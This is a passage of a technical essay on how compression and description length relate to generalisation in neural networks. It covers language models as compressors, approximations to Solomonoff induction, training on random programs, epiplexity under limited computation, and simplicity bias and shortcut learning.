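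This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, but the penalty affects more than complexity, because it also stops the network from memorising wrong labels. Symmetric cross-entropy achieved similar gains on two of the three data sets without targeting complexity. The type of small network matters too. When Ghosh and Motani scattered noisily labelled digits across different positions in an image, they used a small network that was largely insensitive to position, and reported a test error 27% lower than with other methods. The large network probably benefited from imitating a network whose inductive bias suited the task, and not just from being simpler.

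## Language models and Solomonoff induction

A language model's training loss is a code length, the number of bits needed to encode the training text using the model's predictions. Some researchers go further and argue that language models approximate Solomonoff induction.

### Turning predictions into a compressed file

Arithmetic coding uses a language model's predictions to encode a text as a file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on. If the model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval shrinks to a length of 1/64, and about six binary digits are enough to identify it. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover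 the tokens.

For a longer text, the file's length in bits is the sum of log2(1/p) over all tokens, plus a bit or two. That sum is the training loss, so lowering the loss on a text by 1,000 bits shortens its file by 1,000 bits. We can also turn a compressor into a predictor by giving a symbol a probability of 2^-l if adding it to the text makes the compressed file l bits longer. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this method to continue half-finished pictures with gzip, though the results were very noisy.

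Every language model is therefore a compressor, just as gzip is a predictor. To predict as Solomonoff's mixture would, a model must meet a much stronger requirement, which is that on every sequence its loss exceeds that of any program by at most about the program's length. gzip compresses Wikipedia to a third of its size but fails this requirement, because it can't predict the next digit of π however many it has processed, while a short program can compute them all.

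### Text, images and sound

Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a share of the original, not counting the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
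| PNG (designed for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (designed for sound) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech.

The text result is the least surprising, because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. But Chinchilla also beat PNG on images and FLAC on speech, despite training almost entirely on text. It processed the data in blocks of 2,048 bytes, and its predictions improved as it got further into a block, although its weights stayed fixed. This adaptation to earlier input is called in-context learning. Transformers do not have this ability automatically. The small one in the table, trained only on Wikipedia, more than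 doubled the size of the images and speech.

The comparison changes if the file has to include the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the file for one gigabyte of text would be about 14,000% of the original size. Chinchilla saves about 0.15 gigabytes per gigabyte of text compared with LZMA2, so it would have to compress nearly a terabyte to offset its own size. The small Transformer adds only 6.4 megabytes, which raises its compression rate on text to 17.7%, still better than LZMA2's. A prequential code would not include the weights at all.

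### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models that compress text better are also more capable. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models from different developers needed to compress web pages, code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They compared these figures with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95, so scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell.

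Huang and colleagues left out poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise, and limited the context to 1,900 tokens. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, used a larger collection of unseen code and found that the relationship for coding ability was logarithmic rather than linear. This means that cutting bits per character from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the score as much as cutting them from 0.4 to 0.2. The two results may be compatible, since a short piece of a logarithmic curve looks almost straight.

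These correlations make bits per character a useful measure of a model, but they are not evidence that the model is a universal predictor. A model can compress web pages better because it has stored more facts, without being better at working out an unfamiliar rule. Huang and colleagues also studied mainly base models, which are trained only to predict text, so the correlations may not hold for the chat models that most people use.

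### In-context learning as a mixture of predictors

Next-token training should produce some in-context learning, for a mathematical reason. Suppose half the training sequences consist only of 1s and the other half come from a fair coin. If a sequence starts with three 1s, the all-1s source is eight times as likely as the coin, so the best probability for another 1 is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2, or about 94%. A network that minimises its loss must learn to do this calculation, or an equivalent one, on the symbols it has read.

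In general, the lowest possible loss belongs to the mixture predictor that weights each source by its share of the training sequences. If the sources were all possible programs, with shares of 2^-length, this would be Solomonoff's mixture. A real network only comes close to the minimum, however. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the mixture's guarantee survives. They prove that if a predictor's expected loss on a whole sequence is at most η bits above the minimum, its total squared error on a source with share w is at most about

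1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w).

If a source supplies one sequence in a million, the exact mixture's total squared error on a sequence from that source is at most about 14. With η = 0.01 bits, this bound rises to nearly 11,000.

The second term reflects errors that a predictor can actually make. If an opening occurs in one training sequence in a million, replacing the next 10,000 predictions after it with guesses that give 0 and 1 equal probability adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss. But on a source that always starts with that opening and then follows a fixed rule, the predictor guesses 10,000 times in a row. The extra error, averaged over all sources by their share of the training data, is only about as large as η. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect average loss and still fail badly on a rare source, even one with a short program.

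### Networks trained on random programs

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture, but running random programs produces samples from it. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such samples. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and ran each for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells and up to 256 symbols of output. They proved that a network trained this way would converge to Solomonoff's predictions if these limits grew without bound and the network could learn the distribution perfectly.

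To judge the networks, Grau-Moya and colleagues needed an estimate of the ideal loss, which is the loss of Solomonoff's mixture. They removed pointless instructions from each program and used the length of the remaining code as an upper bound. Every architecture they tried achieved a lower loss than this bound, without seeing the programs. But the bound is loose, as they acknowledge. The mixture adds up the probabilities of every program that prints the same output, so its loss could be much lower.

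*Learning Universal Predictors* tested networks on a simpler kind of data, in which the probability of each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. This allowed an exact comparison, because a method called context tree weighting can calculate the best possible Bayesian mixture for such data. After training on this data, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched that mixture. Networks can therefore learn to predict as a Bayesian mixture does, at least for a class of sources far smaller than the class of all programs.

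Training on random programs also helped slightly with other tasks. The Transformers became a little more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and LSTMs benefited most on the simpler bit sequences. Solomonoff's guarantee holds at any length, but Transformers trained directly on the algorithmic tasks or the bit sequences failed to predict sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. LSTMs did best on the longer bit sequences.

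### Learning which programs to use

Most random programs print nothing interesting, so in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs. The generator and the learner are both transformers that start with random weights. In each round, the generator writes programs, a simple universal computer runs them, and the learner trains to predict the bytes the programs print.

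The generator needs a reward for useful programs. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by printing random bytes, from which the learner learns nothing. They settled on a reward that is high when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. Output that the learner already predicts well barely moves the weights, and random bytes move them in unrelated directions.

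They compared this method with two fixed sources of training data. One drew programs at random from the same language, favouring short ones as Solomonoff's prior does. The other used random grammars, which produce nested structures like those of human language. They then tested the learners on text, code, images, speech, music and DNA, without training them on any of it.

The learner's loss on these natural data fell as a power law in the computation used for self-play. It fell much more slowly with the fixed prior over programs. The grammars gave better results than self-play on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech. The generator also found programs for well-known number sequences, including the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. A sample of 164 million programs from the fixed prior included no recognisable family except arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7.

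Self-play also produced in-context learning. After enough examples in its context, the learner could reverse strings, recall paired items and simulate a stack (a simple kind of memory) with almost no errors. When it had to infer that the task was to add two numbers, it began to predict the last four binary digits correctly after about four examples and the first four after about eight. Learners trained on the fixed prior showed little in-context learning.

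The models had fewer than 25 million weights, so the results may not carry over to large ones. Cowsik and colleagues also used the loss on text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the natural data slightly influenced training. Self-play cannot teach the learner facts about the world, such as the vocabulary of English, however long it continues. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that natural data teach a model both facts and general patterns, and that programs can supply only the patterns.

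The earlier paper *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) had also found that training on the output of random computations improves predictions on real data. Such results support the idea that real data share regularities with the output of programs. They give less support to Solomonoff's weighting of programs, because favouring short programs worked much less well than choosing programs to suit the learner.

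*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that synthetic data alone also cannot explain why these networks succeed on new inputs. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained each network on at most 64 million of the roughly 10^315 possible sequences of 256 symbols. By the no-free-lunch theorem, success on the rest also depends on an inductive bias the network had before training. The differences between LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same data support this argument.

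### Deep learning as a search for programs

If networks learn something like short programs, it should be possible to find them in the weights. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) collects evidence of this kind and proposes that deep learning works because it is a practical way of searching for simple algorithms built from reusable parts. He suggests that gradient descent reaches the kind of solution that Solomonoff induction looks for, without trying programs one after another.

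His clearest example is grokking in a small transformer that learns addition modulo 113. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that such a network learns. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers a and b becomes adding two angles. For each possible answer c, it then calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several frequencies k. All of these values equal 1 for the right answer, while for wrong answers they tend to cancel out. The circle appears in the weights at about the time the network starts to generalise, and tests that disable parts of the network confirm what the parts do.

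Researchers have found similar structures in larger networks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a unit that responds to dogs' heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. Many language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. These heads form quite suddenly during training, just as the model gets much better at in-context learning.

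This is good evidence that networks can learn algorithms, but Furman accepts that it does not show that they always do, or that training consistently prefers simple ones. Researchers can only report the mechanisms they manage to find, so the examples may not be typical. An algorithm that people can understand is also not necessarily the shortest. In Python, addition modulo 113 takes one short line, and the method with circles and cosines would be a strange way to write it. That method may be simple for a network, which works with sums and products of continuous values, but then simplicity is being measured in the network's own language.

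Some commenters objected that the essay only restates the obvious fact that programs are functions and so can be seen as complicated curves. Furman replied that he was making a different claim, that what looks like curve fitting is in fact similar to Solomonoff induction. This claim isn't trivial, because it could be false, but it isn't yet precise enough to test in general.

Commenters also objected to the term "program synthesis". It already has an established meaning, and the methods it covers also build in assumptions about the problem through their choice of representation. Furman chose the term because gradient descent seems to construct programs instead of listing them. The dispute is partly about words, but it also raises again the question of which language to use when measuring simplicity. Furman agrees that random weights strongly favour simple functions, but warns that this claim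 can easily be worded so that it is true by definition.

### The case that language models are only statistical compressors

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that ordinary training makes language models approximate Solomonoff's prior. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject this. If the training data come from a distribution Q, the expected loss of a model R is

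H(Q) + KL(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the data themselves. The loss is lowest when R equals Q, so training teaches the model to reproduce its data, whatever they are. Nothing in the objective gives more weight to short programs. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's.

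This argument is correct about the objective and is consistent with the reasoning behind the experiments on random programs. Training on the same objective leads to Solomonoff's mixture if the training data are sampled from that mixture, but human text is not. The argument does not establish what a network does on sequences unlike its training data. The objective does not determine the network's predictions there, so the network's inductive bias matters.

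Zenil and colleagues also directly tested 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting streams of digits produced by 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky-Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 10% can never fall more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits.

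Solomonoff induction, however, is guaranteed only to stay within the length of a program for the code, not within 3.32 bits, and in most languages such a program would take far more than 36 bits. A language model also loses some bits learning that the text contains only digits, because words or punctuation often follow a digit in ordinary text. The longer streams, of 256 symbols, are better evidence. On these, the three models nearest the 3.32-bit limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the code a smaller weight. Others kept falling further behind, which a universal predictor could not do forever. At least some language models therefore do not seem to have the bounded regret that defines Solomonoff's method, even relative to a very simple code.

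Zenil and colleagues also argue that systems which only imitate a distribution cannot keep improving themselves without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit programs, equations or causal models and testing them. Current systems such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra write long working programs and prove new theorems, so starting from next-token prediction has not confined them to repeating patterns in text. Zenil and colleagues do not regard these systems as purely statistical language models, because the systems combine neural networks with symbolic methods. But they define model synthesis by what a system does, so a neural network that builds and tests programs also performs it. Their claim is therefore hard to refute, because it exempts any language model that succeeds at such work.

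These abilities do not show that the systems approximate Solomonoff induction either. Its guarantee covers every sequence a program can produce. Human mathematicians prove theorems without predicting all such sequences well, and a system can do the same.

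## Limited computation and tasks where simplicity misleads

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not the time needed to find or run it. Some data therefore have short descriptions but are impossible to learn in practice. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks like coin tosses. If the generator's code takes 5,000 bits and the seed 256, a program of about 5,256 bits can print a billion bits of output. Solomonoff's mixture would lose at most about 5,256 bits on the whole sequence. But if the generator is secure, no learner with a feasible amount of computing time can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance.

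The description-length bound still holds in this case, since a learner that found the program would predict well, but finding it could require trying 2^256 seeds.

### Limits on running time

The time-bounded complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. Unlike K, it is computable, because we can run every program up to about the length of x for t steps and take the shortest that prints x. For a string of 1,000 bits, this could require running about 2^1000 programs.

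Whether there is a much faster way is a central question in cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, as multiplying two large primes seems to be. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist exactly when K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some fixed polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of strings of length n. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions also exist exactly when some efficiently generated source produces data that are hard, on average, to compress almost as well as possible.

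Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, modifies Solomonoff's mixture to favour programs that are both short and fast. A simple version divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. The speed prior is computable, but it does not solve the problem, because pseudorandom generators are fast. If printing a billion bits takes a trillion steps, the running time lowers the program's weight only as much as adding about 40 bits would. The speed prior would still learn to predict the sequence, so if the generator is secure, no feasible computer can calculate its predictions.

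### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the time limit on the model that predicts the data. They start with a source X, such as a random draw of a whole data set, and consider only models that can assign a probability to a data set, and generate one, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log2(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over draws from the source. This is a two-part message like Hinton and van Camp's, but with a limit on running time. The epiplexity of the source is the length of P*, which measures the structure that a model can use in the time available. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

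A sequence of n fair coin tosses has n bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every bit a probability of 1/2. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy or epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for models limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed has nearly n bits of entropy and almost constant epiplexity, like the coin tosses. But the time-bounded complexity K^t of any one output string is at most about the length of the seed plus a constant. The results differ because epiplexity describes a source of strings, while K^t describes a single string. A program can contain the seed of one string, but it can't contain the right seed for every draw, and trying all the seeds takes too long.

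### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to explain three results of information theory that seem to conflict with experience. One is that computation cannot add much information. If a program f turns x into f(x), then K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant. Yet the game-playing system AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from the rules and a training algorithm. Both have short descriptions, but the resulting weights take up megabytes. The short program that produces the weights could replace them only if we had unlimited time to run it, so computation can add information when time is limited.

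They illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so all 256 rules have short descriptions. They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. With rule 15, the transformers quickly learned everything, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, the transformers made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was almost zero. With rule 54, the transformers kept improving with more computation, which gave high epiplexity.

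With unlimited computation, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. But multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that the symmetry between the two orders fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist. Finzi and colleagues prove that it also fails for time-bounded entropy. They also trained some models on chess games with the moves followed by the final position, and others with the final position followed by the moves. With enough computation, the second order had higher entropy and higher epiplexity, presumably because working out the moves from the final position requires more knowledge of chess.

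The remaining paradox concerns the idea that a model trained to predict data can learn at most the process that generated them. In one experiment, each example began with a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, followed by 512 symbols drawn from it. The model's input left out part of the table. The generating program only had to look up probabilities in the full table, but the model also had to estimate the missing ones from the symbols so far. The model learned to do both, and epiplexity was higher than when the whole table was visible or the whole table was missing.

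A further experiment with rule 54 shows that the best description can depend on the computing budget. With small budgets, the best models predicted the final row directly, and their descriptions grew longer as the budget increased, probably because they learned more about the patterns that move along the row. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, probably by applying the simple rule repeatedly. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly. The short program already existed, but smaller budgets did not allow enough time to run it.

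### Estimates for real data

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search only among trained neural networks. For each computing budget, they vary the network's size and the amount of training data to find the shortest total message. They estimate the network's share of the message from prequential regret or with a requential code. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger, but both methods rank data sets similarly. The estimates are not upper limits on epiplexity, because a better model would shorten the total message but could make either part longer.

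With a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. This ranking fits the observation that models pretrained on text adapt to a wider range of tasks than models pretrained on images, but a comparison of three kinds of data is weak evidence that epiplexity is the cause.

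The chess experiment also tested performance on new tasks. After further training, models that had seen the final position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. However, only these models had practised making predictions from a written position, which is also the input for the judging task. They may have done better because the structure they learned was more relevant to that task, rather than because they learned more structure.

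The evidence on choosing training data comes from Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that Jiang and colleagues published in 2025. As training proceeds, the method samples more from the parts of a data set on which the loss is falling fastest. A language model with 1.3 billion weights did better on other tasks with this method than with ordinary sampling, and Finzi and colleagues estimate that the selected data had higher epiplexity. But the prequential estimate measures how far the loss falls during training, so a method that favours data on which the loss falls quickly will tend to raise it. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns and does not guarantee that this structure is useful for any particular task.

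### The cryptographic assumption

Finzi and colleagues prove that sources with arbitrarily high epiplexity exist if there are one-way functions that resist non-uniform attackers, which run in polynomial time and may use a limited amount of advice prepared for each input length. Their theorem about order requires one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that only rearrange the possible inputs. Even with these assumptions, they prove only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size, whereas their estimates for some natural data grow much faster, as a power law.

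Nobody has proved or disproved that one-way functions exist. They could not exist if P equalled NP, because every problem whose solutions are easy to check would then also be easy to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics as of 3 December 2026.

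The assumption also survives the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This hypothesis said that solving the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of a constant times

n log log n / √(log n).

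This exponent grows almost as fast as n, while in a polynomial-time algorithm it would grow only as log n. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow also predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method for such problems. Breaking a particular cipher also would not refute the assumption, which requires only that some suitable one-way function exists.

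### Whether epiplexity repairs the algorithmic account

Epiplexity revises the algorithmic account's claim about real data without replacing the account. The regularities in the data must have short descriptions that a learner can use in the time available, and epiplexity makes this requirement precise. The description-length bound needs no change because it does not depend on running time. Epiplexity still measures program length, so it depends on the choice of programming language.

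The definition also leaves out the time needed to find the program. Suppose a secure cipher with one fixed, secret key produces the labels. A short program that contains the key can label every example quickly, so the labels have low epiplexity and no time-bounded entropy. Yet no feasible learner could find the key from the examples, unless its information vantage point already included the key. Limited memory can also be an obstacle. In 2018 Ran Raz proved that learning parity takes exponentially many random examples if the learner's memory is too small. The practical estimates of epiplexity consider only networks that training has found, so they leave out programs that training can't find, but they depend on the networks' inductive bias as well as on the data.

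Finzi and colleagues look for data with high epiplexity, while the description-length bound is tighter for models with short descriptions. The two are compatible because a model can learn a lot of structure from a very large data set and still have a description that is short relative to the number of examples.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

A short rule can be easy to find, fit the training data and still be the wrong one. For instance, a network might recognise cows by the grass behind them and fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

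Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied simplicity bias with artificial data. Each input had 50 numbers and belonged to one of two classes. A single cut-off on the first number separated the classes perfectly. Each of the other 49 also determined the class, but the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cut-offs. Trained networks used only the first number. Shuffling the other 49 among the inputs did not change the networks' accuracy, while shuffling the first reduced it to chance. Yet when Shah and colleagues removed the first number, the same kind of network learned the bands and made no errors.

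The result was the same for images that combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images perfectly using only the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

The preference for simple features can also harm predictions on new data from the same source as the training data. Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so that using it alone gave at most 95% accuracy, while any other feature still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simplest feature and got about 95% of new examples right. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of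 a feature. They give such a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

With enough examples, a learner that minimised description length would stop using the noisy feature. A code based on that feature uses one bit for each label on which the feature is uninformative, or 0.1 bits per example on average. If a rule based on the bands took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter message once there were more than 10,000 examples.

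### How the preferred feature changes with more data

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* tests whether networks switch features in this way. For a predictor p and N training examples, the expected length of the two-part message is

L(p) + N × (average loss of p in bits),

where L(p) is the description length of p. Simple features win when N is small, and more accurate ones win when N is large.

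In the experiments, small networks were trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit always determined the label, and the digit's colour agreed with the label in 75% of the images. A code based on colour takes about 0.81 bits per label, while a code based on the digit takes almost none once the network can read digits reliably. Colour is easier to learn, so the theory predicts that networks will use colour when the training set is small and switch to the digit as it grows.

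In the other version, 15% of the labels were wrong for the digit shown, so a code based on digits takes about 0.61 bits per label. The link between colour and label was reversed in half of the images, which made colour useless on its own. A column of pixels at the edge of each image, called the watermark, showed whether the link was reversed. A network that memorised all 100 watermark patterns could combine them with colour to predict every label. Here the theory predicts a switch from digits to watermarks.

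To predict when each switch would happen, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and estimated L(p) from the prequential regret. They then trained new networks on the full data and shuffled one feature at a time to see which the networks relied on most. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour earlier when it was less reliable, and switched to watermarks later when there were more patterns to memorise.

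This is good evidence that description length affects which features networks use, although "simple" here means quick for this kind of network to learn, not short as a computer program. The evidence compares measurements on separate features with the network's choice between them, unlike the correlation between regret and test error on the same task. The study used networks with only two hidden layers, on tasks with clearly separate features. The networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

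Collecting more data has opposite effects in the two versions. If colour is the unreliable feature, more data make the network more robust by leading it to use the digits, but if the watermark is unreliable, more data can lead it to stop using them. A network may therefore be most robust with an intermediate amount of data.

### Tasks that suit a weaker bias

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which the usual preference for simple functions is too strong. They replaced the ReLU in small fully connected networks with an activation function that could take almost any shape. They repeatedly trained networks with this function, then adjusted its shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down along straight lines between training examples.

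On four standard image datasets, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. Those that started as a ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in common use. When the networks had to give the class as a number on a scale instead of choosing among ten options, the learned activation functions improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

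On 16 tabular data sets, ReLU networks often did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between data sets. These results qualify Goldblum and colleagues' finding that image networks predict well on tabular data, because a bias can work without being the best available.

The largest improvements were on arithmetic. With an activation function shaped like a sine wave, networks learned modular addition about ten times faster and without the long delay of grokking. Over 22 algorithmic tasks, average accuracy was 19.9% with ReLU and 61.5% with a single activation function learned from all of them. Because this function was tested on the tasks it was learned from, the result does not show how well it would work on new ones, although functions learned for one task often helped with others.

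These results are evidence against the idea that preferring simpler functions always helps. They are compatible with the narrower claim that the target must have a short description in the code given by the network's own prior, because a wave-shaped activation function probably shortens the description of modular addition in that code.

### Data from a changed source

The description-length bound assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. In the first coloured-digit task, a network that relies on colour is right 75% of the time, and the bound can guarantee that it will do about as well on new images from the same source. If the link between colour and label is reversed, the same network is right only 25% of the time. Its description length and training error have not changed, so no bound based on these two quantities could have predicted the failure.

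To predict how a network will perform on data from a new source, we need to know which features it uses and how they relate to the labels there. The two-part code helps identify the features, but knowing how they relate to the new labels requires an assumption about the world or examples from the new source. Teney and colleagues used such examples in an experiment on images that each combined a digit with a photograph. In the training data, both the digit and the photograph predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits, so they did no better than guessing when only the photograph matched the label. Teney and colleagues then chose an activation function using held-out images in which only the photographs were informative, which shifted the networks towards the photographs. But when training continued long enough, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.
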